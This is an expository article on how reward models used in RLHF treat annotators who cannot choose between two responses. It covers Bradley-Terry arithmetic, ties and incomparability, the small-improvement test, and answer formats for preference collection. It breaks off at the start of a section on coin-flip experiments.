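# Annotator indecision in reward models: ties, fuzzy degrees or sets of probabilities

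## Reward models and annotators who cannot decide

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. Developers train it to predict which of two responses people prefer. Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for fitting language models to what people want when nobody can write down a rule for it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the basic recipe. Developers teach a language model to follow instructions, collect human judgments and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses higher.

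The judgments are mostly comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. This is easier than writing a good response, but sometimes the annotator cannot choose. The responses may be nearly identical, one may be safer and the other more useful, or the annotator may not know the subject. An *undecided answer* is an annotator's report that they cannot call either response better, whatever the reason.

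Whether an annotator's indecision reaches the data depends on the form they fill in. A five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" has a tie in the middle. The eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its Claude models has no midpoint, so an annotator who sees no difference must still lean one way. According to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, almost everyone reduces the answers to one chosen and one rejected response before training.

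In an early study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors could prefer a clip, call the two equally good, or say that they were unable to compare them. The researchers counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and discarded the pairs that contractors were unable to compare.

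### From comparisons to rewards

The formula that turns comparisons into numbers dates from 1952, and its original use was ranking competitors such as sports teams. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. With each strength written as the exponential of a reward, this becomes

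$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where σ is the logistic function. Only the *reward gap* matters, the reward of A minus the reward of B. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. A gap of 0 means a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 means 0.73, and a gap of 3 means 0.95. Read backwards, the gap is the log-odds that A is the preferred response, log(p/(1 − p)).

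Each team in a sports league plays many matches, and chatbots on public comparison sites are also compared many times. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites Chatbot Arena, where visitors had made more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. But a response in a reward model's training set is typically compared only once, with one other response. One comparison is too few to estimate the response's strength, so developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and rely on the network to generalise from other prompts and responses.

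Training then amounts to logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. Write Δ for the reward gap and μ for the label: 1 if the annotator preferred A, 0 if B. The cross-entropy loss for one judgment is

$$\ell(\Delta) = -\mu \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-\mu)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr).$$

At a gap of 0, the loss is 0.69 whether the annotator preferred A or B. At a gap of 2, it is 0.13 if the annotator preferred A and 2.13 if the annotator preferred B, so the loss is much larger for confident mistakes than for hesitant ones. The slope of the loss is σ(Δ) − μ, the predicted probability minus the label, and training moves the gap against that slope. With many judgments of one pair, the updates cancel when the predicted probability equals the average label. The formula also works for values of μ between 0 and 1, which is how Christiano and colleagues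 could enter "equally good" as 0.5.

A trained reward model commonly steers the language model in one of two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the rewards matters here, and Sun and colleagues conclude that a reward model need not get the probabilities right so long as it ranks responses correctly. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gap between rewards also matters. The usual objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the language model has drifted from its starting point. The exact solution multiplies the original odds of writing A rather than B by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, so a small β magnifies the effect of the reward gap Δ.

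### One hundred judgments

Suppose that 100 annotators each judge the same two responses once. 45 prefer A, 25 prefer B, and 30 are undecided.

A developer can drop the 30 undecided votes. A then has 45 of the remaining 70, which gives a preference probability of 0.643 and a reward gap of log(45/25) = 0.588. Or the developer can split the undecided votes evenly by giving each a label of 0.5. A then has 60 votes out of 100, and the gap is log(60/40) = 0.405.

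| What happens to the 30 undecided answers | Probability of preferring A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.643 | 0.588 |
| Split evenly | 0.60 | 0.405 |
| Forced choice, all 30 pick B | 0.45 | −0.201 |
| Forced choice, all 30 pick A | 0.75 | 1.099 |

Each treatment implies an assumption about how the undecided annotators would have chosen. Dropping them gives the same result as assuming they would have divided like everyone else, about 19 to 11 in favour of A. Splitting them assigns 15 to each side. Reinforcement learning amplifies this seemingly minor difference. With β at 0.1, the gap of 0.588 from dropping multiplies the odds of A over B by about 357, while the gap of 0.405 from splitting multiplies them by about 58.

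A forced choice only hides the indecision. The 30 undecided annotators still pick a response, perhaps the longer one or the one on the left, so the result can fall anywhere between the last two rows of the table. If it comes out at 60 to 40, the file looks the same as one from 100 people who all had an opinion.

There is little evidence on how much it matters in practice how ties are handled. *RENEW* (2026), a method for training world models (networks that predict what an environment will do next) from preferences, excludes ties by default. *RENEW* also tests including them with a label of 0.5 in three puzzle environments, and reports small differences with no consistent direction, most of them within the confidence intervals. But the judge in that experiment was a program that declared a tie only when two predictions had identical errors. Those ties were true equalities, whereas an annotator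 who cannot decide may be comparing options that are not equal.

Human judges in Chatbot Arena declare more ties when two chatbots are closely matched. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, looked at pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes. The median tie rate was 11.4%, but it rose to 21.1% among pairs whose decisive votes were within ten percentage points of an even split. Counting ties as half-votes instead of dropping them lowered the 10th percentile of the margins from 0.133 to 0.105, which raised the number of judgments needed to detect a real difference by about 60%. In the running example, A's margin over one half falls from 0.143 to 0.10. The number of judgments needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so it roughly doubles. Lee studied how to rank chatbots and did not train reward models, but the arithmetic is the same.

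*EditReward* (2025), a reward model for image editing, uses a variant of the even split. It is based on the observation that an overall tie often hides opposite strengths, with one image following the instruction better and the other looking better. It turns each such tie into two training samples with opposing labels. In a model with a single reward per response, though, the two samples add up to a label of 0.5 counted twice, so any gain in information would have to come from keeping the two dimensions separate.

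### What a probability of one half can mean

A Bradley-Terry model comes closest to expressing indecision when it gives two responses equal rewards. Trained models often fail to do this even when annotators see a tie. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested a large public reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. On average, it gave its favoured response a probability of 0.76, not far below the 0.84 it gave when annotators agreed on a winner. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, describes the same fault in plain Bradley-Terry training.

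A model's output of 0.5 can rest on a thousand comparisons that went 500 each way, which is strong evidence of an even split. It can also come from a network that was trained on nothing like either response and so has no basis for scoring one higher. Ten new judgments in favour of A would move A's share from 0.500 to only 0.505 after the thousand comparisons, but to 0.917 if the earlier record were one vote each way.

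Conflict is another kind of indecision, and it can occur even when no evidence is missing. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, imagine a person choosing whether a runaway trolley spares their mother or a thousand other people. The person may know every relevant fact and still have no answer they would stand behind. Flanigan and Si contrast this with a choice between sparing an old sandwich and sparing a plastic bag, where there is little reason to favor either. A forced comparison cannot distinguish the two cases, and the Bradley-Terry model treats any indecision as noise around a difference in score.

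Philosophers object more generally that a single probability can be too precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* asks how confident one should be that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. If the answer is 0.75, why not 0.75001? The same question applies to the 0.643 in the running example, since it comes from 70 people and leaves out 30.

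Three representations are meant to keep the information that the single number loses. A *tie model* extends Bradley-Terry by giving "neither is better" its own probability, which is highest when the two rewards are close. The 30 undecided answers then become an outcome to predict. Statisticians have had such models since the 1960s.

A *fuzzy degree* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how true a vague statement such as "A is better" is. It is not a probability. A response can be better to degree 0.6, just as a man can be tall to degree 0.6, even when all the relevant facts are known. Some versions record support and opposition separately and treat whatever is left, up to 1, as hesitation.

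A *set of probabilities* allows more than one value for the probability of preferring A. In the running example, the set might contain every value from 0.45 to 0.75, the full range that a forced choice could have produced, with none ranked above another.

### One annotator, many annotators and the model

Calling preferences "uncertain" conflates three conditions, only two of which appear in the running example. The 30 undecided answers show indecision, where an individual annotator cannot choose. The 45 to 25 split shows disagreement between annotators, each of whom may be quite sure. The third condition is uncertainty in the reward model's prediction due to limited data, which neither figure measures.

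Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair, and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They attribute most of the disagreement to taste and vague prompts, and only a minority to errors. Developers often settle disagreements by majority vote, which in the running example turns 45 against 25 into the label "A". On that pair alone, the loss would then have no minimum. It would keep falling as the reward gap grew, until other data or some limit on training stopped it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead builds soft labels, fractions between 0 and 1, from the several annotations. These preserve the disagreement, but a 0.5 could come either from annotators who disagreed with each other or from annotators who were each undecided.

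The standard vocabulary also fails to separate indecision from disagreement. Machine-learning researchers divide uncertainty into *epistemic*, uncertainty about the right prediction that more or better evidence could reduce, and *aleatoric*, randomness in the data that no evidence removes. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that report their own uncertainty, explains how Bradley-Terry handles each. The model treats a label as the flip of a weighted coin. The flip accounts for all of the aleatoric uncertainty, including both indecision and disagreement, and any remaining uncertainty about the rewards is epistemic by assumption.

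*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures human uncertainty separately, as the spread among several people's reward annotations for the same action. But that spread would be zero if every annotator were undecided and gave the same middling score.

The usual way to estimate a reward model's own uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward models and see how far their outputs differ. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 to choose which clips to show people next. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained on the same preference data scored the same responses, and the variance of their rewards for a response ranged from 3 to 14. The standard deviation was therefore at least 1.7, about three times the larger gap in the running example. Some of this spread may be harmless, because Bradley-Terry fixes only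 the differences between rewards. Two models can agree on every comparison while one scores everything 5 points higher, and the variance of a single response's reward would count that offset as disagreement.

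## What "cannot decide" can mean, and how to find out

The 30 undecided annotators in the running example all gave the same answer, but perhaps for different reasons. There are at least five possible reasons, and a developer would want to respond differently to each.

The simplest meaning of "cannot decide" is that the responses are equally good. For example, a user asks for the capital of Australia, and one response is "Canberra" while the other is "The capital is Canberra."

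An annotator may also be unable to decide because the merits of the responses conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One response urges the user to see a doctor and mentions diabetes and brain tumours, while another tells the user to relax and get some sleep. An annotator who cares about both caution and the user's peace of mind can see what each response does well and still not prefer either overall.

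Sometimes the annotator cannot decide because they lack a fact. For example, two responses give different maximum doses of a painkiller, and the annotator does not know which is right. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Six of them were unsure of their judgments, and some noted that more information about the patients might change their decision.

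An annotator may also be unable to decide because the instructions are vague. For example, one response may cover the subject in a paragraph and the other in two pages, and the instructions don't specify whether brevity counts. Buyl and colleagues point out that annotators typically get little guidance beyond being asked which output is better.

Finally, the annotator may be tired. At the end of a shift, they may see little difference between two long pieces of code because they miss a bug in one that they would have spotted that morning.

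A missing fact, a clearer instruction or rest can resolve the last three. The first two can persist in a rested annotator who knows everything relevant, and they are easy to confuse because in both cases the annotator would truthfully say that neither response is better. *Indifference* means judging the two responses equally good, so a clear improvement to either would make it the preferred one. *Incomparability* means having no ranking of them at all, and a small improvement to one may not create a ranking. Economists call preferences with such gaps *incomplete*.

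### The small-improvement test

The usual way to tell the two apart goes back to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa in 1974. A researcher finds a pair, A and B, on which someone is undecided, and improves A slightly, say by correcting a misspelt name, to make A+. The person clearly prefers A+ to A. The researcher then asks them to compare A+ with B. If A and B were equally good, A+ must be better than B too, because it is better than A. If the person still cannot choose, A and B were not equally good.

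Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies the test to a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying home with his mother. The student could learn that he would be slightly more useful in the war than he had thought and still be no closer to a decision.

The philosopher Ruth Chang regards the options in such choices as "on a par" rather than incomparable. She considers parity a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equal. The difference between parity and incomparability matters little for a reward model, since neither can be represented on a single scale.

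The single scale makes a definite prediction. If A and B have equal rewards, then

$$P(A^+ \succ B) = \sigma(r_{A^+} - r_B) = \sigma(r_{A^+} - r_A) = P(A^+ \succ A),$$

so A+ should beat B exactly as often as it beats A. When A and B are not quite equal, the reward gaps add up. Suppose that 90 of the 100 annotators in the running example prefer A+ to A, which is a gap of 2.20. With undecided answers split evenly, A was already 0.405 ahead of B. The gap between A+ and B should then be about 2.60, and A+ should win 93% of the votes. But if the 30 undecided annotators stay undecided, A+ cannot get more than 85 votes out of 100, counting halves, even if everyone who preferred B switches sides.

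Scoring each response separately for qualities such as safety and usefulness does not reveal incomparability either. If A is safer and B is more useful, neither is better on every score, but the same is true of many pairs that people find easy to rank. Wang's extreme example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. We have to ask people whether they can rank two responses that have different strengths.

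### What can mimic incomparability

Ordinary noise does not invalidate the test if it is equally strong in both comparisons. But the second comparison is probably noisier, because A+ and B differ in dozens of details, while A and A+ differ in only one, which is easy to see. If the noise in the second comparison were four times as large and A and B had identical rewards, an A+ that beats A 90% of the time would beat B only 63% of the time. This noise should at least make answers flip when the same person sees the pair again.

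Perceptual thresholds are more troublesome because they can make responses look incomparable even when every response has an exact place on a single scale. Suppose an annotator notices a difference in reward only when it exceeds 1, and B is better than A by 0.8. The annotator cannot decide between them. A+, a version of A improved by 1.2, is noticeably better than A but only 0.4 better than B, so the annotator cannot decide between A+ and B either.

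It helps to also compare A with B+, a version of B improved by the same amount. The difference is now 2.0, which the annotator notices. This works in general because one of the two original responses must be at least as good as the other, and improving that one puts it ahead by at least the full value of the improvement. A fixed threshold can therefore explain indecision in one of the two comparisons but not both. If both stay undecided, the threshold would have to be higher for dissimilar responses than for similar ones, which makes the single scale much less appealing.

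Missing facts can also look like incomparability. Correcting a misspelt name in one response will not sway an annotator who does not know which painkiller dose is correct, so the test is informative only after somebody has looked up the dose. Some philosophers think that "better" is vague in hard cases, so that it is neither true nor false that A+ is better than B. The test cannot rule this out, which is one reason to use fuzzy degrees.

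### How people do on the test

Messerli and Reuter (2016) tried the test on lay people in *Hard cases of comparison*. One group imagined choosing between careers as a lawyer and as an artist, and another between two equally appealing law firms. The researchers then added two days of holiday to one option. Among those who had initially called neither option better, 78.6% stayed undecided between lawyer and artist, compared with 9.8% between the two firms. In a second study, 60% stayed undecided between going out with friends and doing sports despite a small incentive, while 77% of those choosing between two fitness clubs took the club with the incentive.

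The difference is large, and missing facts do not explain it well, since most people know what an evening with friends is like. But the test also requires that people prefer A+ to A, and many did not say they did. Of the 33 who were still undecided between lawyer and artist after the improvement, only 20 said a legal career was better with the extra holidays than without them. The others may have thought two days did not matter.

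Earlier questions may also have influenced them. In *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice* (2017), Reuter and Messerli had participants name two drinks, two events or two courses of study that they could not rank, and offered a 5% discount on one. When a separate group was asked only whether the discounted option was better than the same option at full price, between 85% and 91% said yes. Among people who had just made a hard comparison, 6 of 21 said yes for drinks, 3 of 14 for events and 17 of 29 for courses. So a researcher should establish that people prefer A+ to A either with different participants or before asking about B.

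The same study also asked whether a coin toss would be an acceptable way to decide, and the answers did not differ significantly between hard and easy choices. When the choice was between courses, 52% accepted a coin toss for a hard choice and 56% for an easy one, and the results for drinks and events showed no significant difference either. Some philosophers had expected people to accept a coin toss between equals and reject it in hard cases.

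A large enough improvement to one option usually settles the choice. Messerli and Reuter asked 71 people who were undecided between law and architecture how many extra days of holiday would make them choose one, and the average answer was about nine. They also found that people who cared more about holidays did not ask for fewer days, which they take as evidence that the careers were roughly comparable. A missing correlation in one small sample is weak evidence for that. The nine-day average is more useful to a developer, because it suggests that one can measure the width of the undecided zone.

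### Experiments on incomplete preferences

Imaginary careers cost nothing to be undecided about. Economists have looked for the same thing in choices with money or goods at stake.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, used monetary gambles. People who are paid for what they choose have a reason to choose something even when they have no preference. Nielsen and Rigotti therefore estimated each subject's preferences from their answers and paid according to the estimate. They found that 39% of subjects expressed incomplete preferences, which they distinguish from indifference. The level of incompleteness hardly changed when the odds were objective, so people seem mostly to have been unsure what they wanted rather than unsure of the odds.

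Cettolin and Riedl tested for incomplete preferences less directly, using choices between uncertain prospects. Certain patterns of answers would fit incomplete preferences and contradict models in which people can rank everything. About half of their subjects showed such patterns. According to the published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), neither mistakes nor "intransitive indifference", the economists' term for what thresholds of perception produce, can explain them. This is direct evidence against perceptual thresholds, the most awkward alternative explanation.

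Another experiment, *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), compared people who had to choose with people who could defer. Most of those who sometimes deferred departed from textbook rationality mainly by deferring, and the choices they did make were fairly consistent. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences fitted most of these people better than one with a complete ranking.

Plain indifference is also common. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people pick as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most chose approximately as if they were maximising a single score that had at least one real tie, and typically more than three.

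None of these subjects were judging chatbot responses, and the shares would surely differ if they were. Still, a large minority of them, or half, showed indecision that was not a tie when an experiment let them express it. A developer who treats every undecided answer as a tie ignores this kind of indecision.

### What votes can and cannot reveal

Most preference data come without such an experiment. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves how much a developer can learn from the votes alone, without assuming a Bradley-Terry model or any other scoring rule for responses.

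In their model, each annotator has stable probabilities of choosing A, choosing B or being undecided about a given pair. An annotator's lean is the probability of choosing A minus the probability of choosing B. Three numbers describe the pair:

- μ, the average lean of all annotators;
- τ, the variance of the lean between annotators, which measures lasting disagreement;
- α, the average probability of being undecided.

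In the running example, μ is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20 and α is 0.30. The value of τ is unknown because each annotator judged the pair only once.

Now take away the undecided option, and suppose that undecided annotators flip a fair coin. A wins with probability (1 + μ)/2, or 60%. From anonymous votes that split 60 to 40 one can recover μ and nothing else. Every pair of non-negative values for α and τ that satisfies

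$$|\mu| + \alpha \le 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \mu^2 + \tau + \alpha \le 1$$

produces exactly the same votes. The share of undecided annotators could be anything from zero to 80%, and a million more votes would not narrow it down. With an even split the ambiguity is complete. All annotators may be choosing at random between responses they find close, half may be firmly for A and half firmly for B, or every single one may be undecided.

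It is also the most favourable case when undecided annotators choose as if by a fair coin. If they favour one response, the count no longer shows even which way annotators lean on average. For example, if 40 people prefer B, nobody prefers A, and 60 are undecided and all pick A because it comes first, the count is again 60 to 40 for A.

Asking the same annotators twice shows how much of their disagreement is lasting. If a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, the covariance between a person's first and second votes equals τ. Equivalently, τ/2 is the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which one person contradicts their own earlier vote. When votes split 60 to 40, two people picked at random disagree 48% of the time. If annotators also contradict themselves 48% of the time, none of the disagreement is lasting. If 45 of 100 annotators always choose A, 25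 always choose B and 30 always flip a coin, they contradict themselves only 15% of the time, and τ is 0.66.

To measure how many annotators are undecided, they need an option to abstain, and α is then the share who use it. Repeating the question is not enough, because a person who flips a coin leaves the same record as one with a weak, changeable preference.

| What annotators do | Average lean (μ) | Lasting disagreement (τ) | Share undecided (α) |
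|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A or B, once | Yes | No | No |
| Choose A or B, twice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Choose A, B or undecided, once | Yes | No | Yes |
| Choose A, B or undecided, twice | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows hold only if undecided annotators choose at random. In the last row, developers also learn whether the same people are undecided each time, and whether those people lean towards A or B when they do choose. An abstention can still mean indifference, incomparability or refusal. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons for "tie" and "incomparable" would reveal the share of each. That assumes annotators use the buttons as intended, so the small-improvement test is still a useful check.

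The proofs also assume that the second answer is a fresh judgment. Annotators who remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent will make disagreement look more lasting than it is. The paper's experiments use only simulated data, so they do not show how badly memory interferes.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* shows that when each annotator gives a limited number of answers, comparisons of two responses are not enough to identify the different preferences annotators hold, however many annotators take part. Rankings of three or more responses are enough.

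### Draws in model arenas

Public chatbot arenas let users vote for a draw, and many have. The usual rating systems, borrowed from chess and video games, treat a draw as a sign that the two models are equally capable and move their ratings closer together.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested that assumption on 106,000 comparisons of text models, 24,000 of search agents and 30,000 of models that handle images. Between 30% and 40% of the comparisons were draws. The researchers went through each dataset in chronological order, predicting each outcome from the current ratings before updating them. In one version, they skipped the update after a draw but still predicted draws.

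Skipping the updates for draws made predictions slightly better. Averaged over the datasets, the relative gain in accuracy was 3.0% for Elo, the chess rating system, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Accuracy was low to begin with. On the search data, for instance, Bradley-Terry went from 46.3% to 47.3% correct. Skipping the same number of updates at random brought no gain, so updating on draws was making the ratings worse.

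The team then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 queries for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The difference between the two models' overall ratings had little effect on how often they drew, except that draws were slightly rarer among the most unequal pairs. This is hard to reconcile with Lee's finding that ties are almost twice as common between closely matched chatbots. The conflict may arise partly because Lee measured closeness by the votes on each pair of chatbots, while Tang and colleagues used the difference in overall ratings.

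Reward models should not ignore ties. When two chatbots both answer an easy question correctly, the draw is good evidence that the two responses deserve the same reward, even though it is weak evidence of which chatbot is better in general. The pattern also suggests that many arena draws reflect indifference. Users were more likely than usual to pick a winner on the most subjective queries, where one might expect merits to conflict. But arena users write their own queries and so probably know what they want, an advantage that paid annotators judging other people's prompts lack.

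### A pilot study

A developer can find out what indecision means in a particular dataset with a fairly small pilot. Forty pairs with ten annotators each give 400 judgments. If 30% are undecided, as in the running example, the 120 undecided answers are enough to estimate how common each cause is to within roughly nine percentage points. The margin is somewhat wider in practice because answers from the same person or about the same pair are related.

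Diagnosing each pair separately would take far more data. Saravanan and colleagues give sample sizes that guarantee the right diagnosis with a chosen level of confidence. For one pair whose true values lie 0.1 from the cut-offs, 95% confidence takes about 960 answers with an undecided option, over 15,000 repeated pairs of votes and some 61,000 single votes. These sample sizes are for the worst case, but they are still a good reason to pool the pairs.

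1. **Ask with four answers.** Offer "A is better", "B is better", "equally good" and "cannot compare". Anyone who cannot compare gives a reason: conflicting merits, a missing fact, unclear instructions or something else. Shuffle which response appears on the left, and record how far into the session each judgment came.
2. **Force a second group to choose.** Give other annotators the same pairs without the two undecided answers. If the first group splits 45 to 25 with 30 undecided and the second splits 66 to 34, then about 21 of the 30 undecided votes went to A, and a forced choice is not a coin toss.
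3. **Repeat the question.** Show the first group the same pairs some days later, mixed with new ones and early in the session. Indecision that has disappeared was probably fatigue or noise.
4. **Supply what was missing.** Where annotators lacked a fact, give it to them. Where the instructions were vague, add a rule and ask again.
5. **Run the small-improvement test on what is left.** Write an A+ and a B+ for each remaining pair, and have other annotators confirm that each beats its original. Then ask the undecided annotators to compare A+ with B, and B+ with A. If they choose the improved response both times, they were indifferent, and a tie is the right record. If only one improvement settles the matter, the likely explanation is a small difference below their threshold. If neither does, try a larger improvement, and note how large it has to be before they can choose.

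## Offering annotators an undecided option

In a pilot study, a developer can offer annotators four answers, ask follow-up questions and run a second round. Collecting a hundred thousand judgments afterwards requires a simpler form, because every extra click costs money. But if the form leaves out an answer, no later analysis can recover which annotators would have chosen it.

### Five answer formats

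A forced choice takes one click, plus whatever effort it takes to settle a hard case, and at best it reveals the average lean.

Adding a "cannot decide" button creates almost no extra work for the annotator. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare forced choice with a format in which people tick every answer they consider reasonable. Someone who would tick both "yes" and "no" when asked whether a comment is toxic must pick one under forced choice. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the ticks cannot be recovered from the forced answers, and that adding a "maybe" option for people who find both answers reasonable makes this possible. In their simulations of choosing an AI judge, one rating per item with this option worked as well as three without it.

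If there are two undecided buttons, such as "equal" and "torn", annotators have to work out why they cannot choose, and the labels must be chosen carefully. Annotators for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) could pick "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge". The second label covers pairs in which both answers are wrong and deserve low rewards, but also pairs that the annotator cannot assess, where the label gives no evidence about rewards.

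Visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote "tie" or "both are bad", and the meaning of "both are bad" drifts over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties held steady. The same voters became harsher over time, which fits the idea that better models had raised their expectations. A "both are bad" vote judges the responses against a standard, while a tie only compares them with each other, which is all that a Bradley-Terry model can use. Developers who want to keep the "both are bad" votes should date them and include some fixed pairs in every batch to measure the drift.

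A strength scale separates firm preferences from weak ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 people compare chatbot responses to their own questions on a five-point scale. They chose "about the same" in 148 of the 821 usable judgments. Ten people judged some pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 34 of the 46 cases where they had called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. These samples are too small to establish a difference in consistency, but the researchers kept only the 291 "much better" judgments for their reward model. People choose the midpoint of such a scale both when they see no difference and when they are torn.

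The most detailed format is a range. Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2021), in *Capturing richer information*, propose that people mark an ellipse along a continuous scale. An annotator might mark everything from 40% to 75% as the share of readers who would prefer A. The developer has to explain what the range stands for, since it could mean the values the annotator thinks possible or the variation the annotator expects among readers. (A slider for how far "A is better" holds looks similar but asks for a fuzzy degree.)

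| Format | What it costs the annotator | What a model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | One click, and the effort of settling hard cases | The average lean, if undecided annotators choose at random |
| One "cannot decide" button | One click | The average lean and the share undecided |
| "Equal" and "torn" | Working out the reason for the indecision | Also how much of the indecision is a true tie |
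| Strength scale | Judging the size of the difference | Which preferences are firm, if people use the steps alike |
| Stated range | Two values instead of one, and longer instructions | How unsure each annotator is about each pair |

### A simulated person with several priorities

How much a forced choice distorts the data depends on what undecided people do when they have to pick. Flanigan and Si studied this with simulated people who have several priorities, each with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Call the total weighted evidence for A $s_A$ and the evidence for B $s_B$. Two thresholds, c and d, determine the person's state of mind:

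- indifferent if $s_A + s_B < c$, because little is at stake;
- torn if $s_A + s_B \ge c$ but $|s_A - s_B| < d\,(s_A + s_B)$, because strong reasons on both sides nearly balance;
- decided otherwise, in favour of the side with more evidence.

Suppose that both thresholds are 0.25 and that an annotator gives safety a weight of 0.5, usefulness 0.3 and brevity 0.2. Response A is safer by 0.6, and B is more useful by 0.8. The evidence is then 0.30 for A and 0.24 for B. The total of 0.54 is above the first threshold, and the difference of 0.06 is less than a quarter of the total, so the annotator is torn. If A were instead briefer by 0.3 and the responses were otherwise equal, the evidence would be 0.06 for A and 0 for B. The total would then be below the first threshold, and the annotator would be indifferent. A Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference in evidence, which is 0.06 in both cases.

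The simulated task was to choose which of five candidates should receive something scarce, such as a kidney. Each candidate had five features, and each priority favoured one feature. A learning program estimated the person's weights from comparisons of two candidates, selecting the comparisons predicted to be most informative. It assumed that people answer as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Flanigan and Si ran the simulation for 40 randomly drawn sets of weights, with three ways for the person to answer when indifferent or torn.

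| What the person does when forced to choose | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the weightiest priority that settles the matter alone | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Regret is the value lost by choosing with the learned weights instead of the true ones. Average regret is a share of the usual gap between the best and worst candidates, and worst-case regret is the largest possible loss as a share of the largest possible gap. Errors in the weights were negligible when people answered as the program assumed, but otherwise reached 14 to 24% of the maximum. People who followed their top priority made it look more important than it was, by 0.13 on average. Those who favoured candidates like themselves pulled the weights towards their own features in 35 of 40 runs.

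Average regret stayed low because the learned weights still pointed in roughly the right direction, so the best candidate usually still ranked first. This is reassuring for a developer who only ranks ordinary responses. Reinforcement learning is riskier because it searches for responses with high learned rewards, which makes it more likely to find the rare cases where those rewards are wrong.

Flanigan and Si then let people report indecision. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the weights, which can be at most 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and to 0.014 after 100. When the program discarded the undecided answers, the error after 100 questions was 0.34. When people were forced to choose and answered exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the error was still 0.16. This ideal forced choice gave a lower error than letting people report indecision only when the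 thresholds were so high that people were undecided about almost everything.

Undecided answers are informative here because they set both a lower and an upper limit on the weights. In the safety example, an answer of "torn" means safety weighs between 0.8 and 2.2 times as much as usefulness. A noiseless forced answer of "A" would mean only that safety weighs at least 1.33 times as much.

Separate buttons for "equal" and "torn" added almost nothing over a single undecided button. One likely reason is that the program was given every candidate's features, so it could calculate whether much was at stake. A reward model that reads two pages of text has to infer this from the text, so the second button might help more there.

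The results depend on other generous assumptions. The simulated people report their state of mind correctly apart from some random noise, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might press the button to avoid thinking. The program also chooses its questions, while most reward models learn from pairs already collected. The simulation is good evidence that undecided answers can carry a lot of information, but the gain will not be the same size for chatbots.

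An undecided button also doesn't help with priorities that concern the whole pattern of decisions. For example, someone may care mostly about spreading benefits equally and a little about their own family. Flanigan and Si prove that separate comparisons can fail to reveal the wish for equality, so the learned rule favours the family every time. The same problem would arise if someone wanted a chatbot to be politically balanced across all its answers.

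### What people do with a coin

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments in which participants decided which of two patients should get a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The undecided option was to flip a coin.

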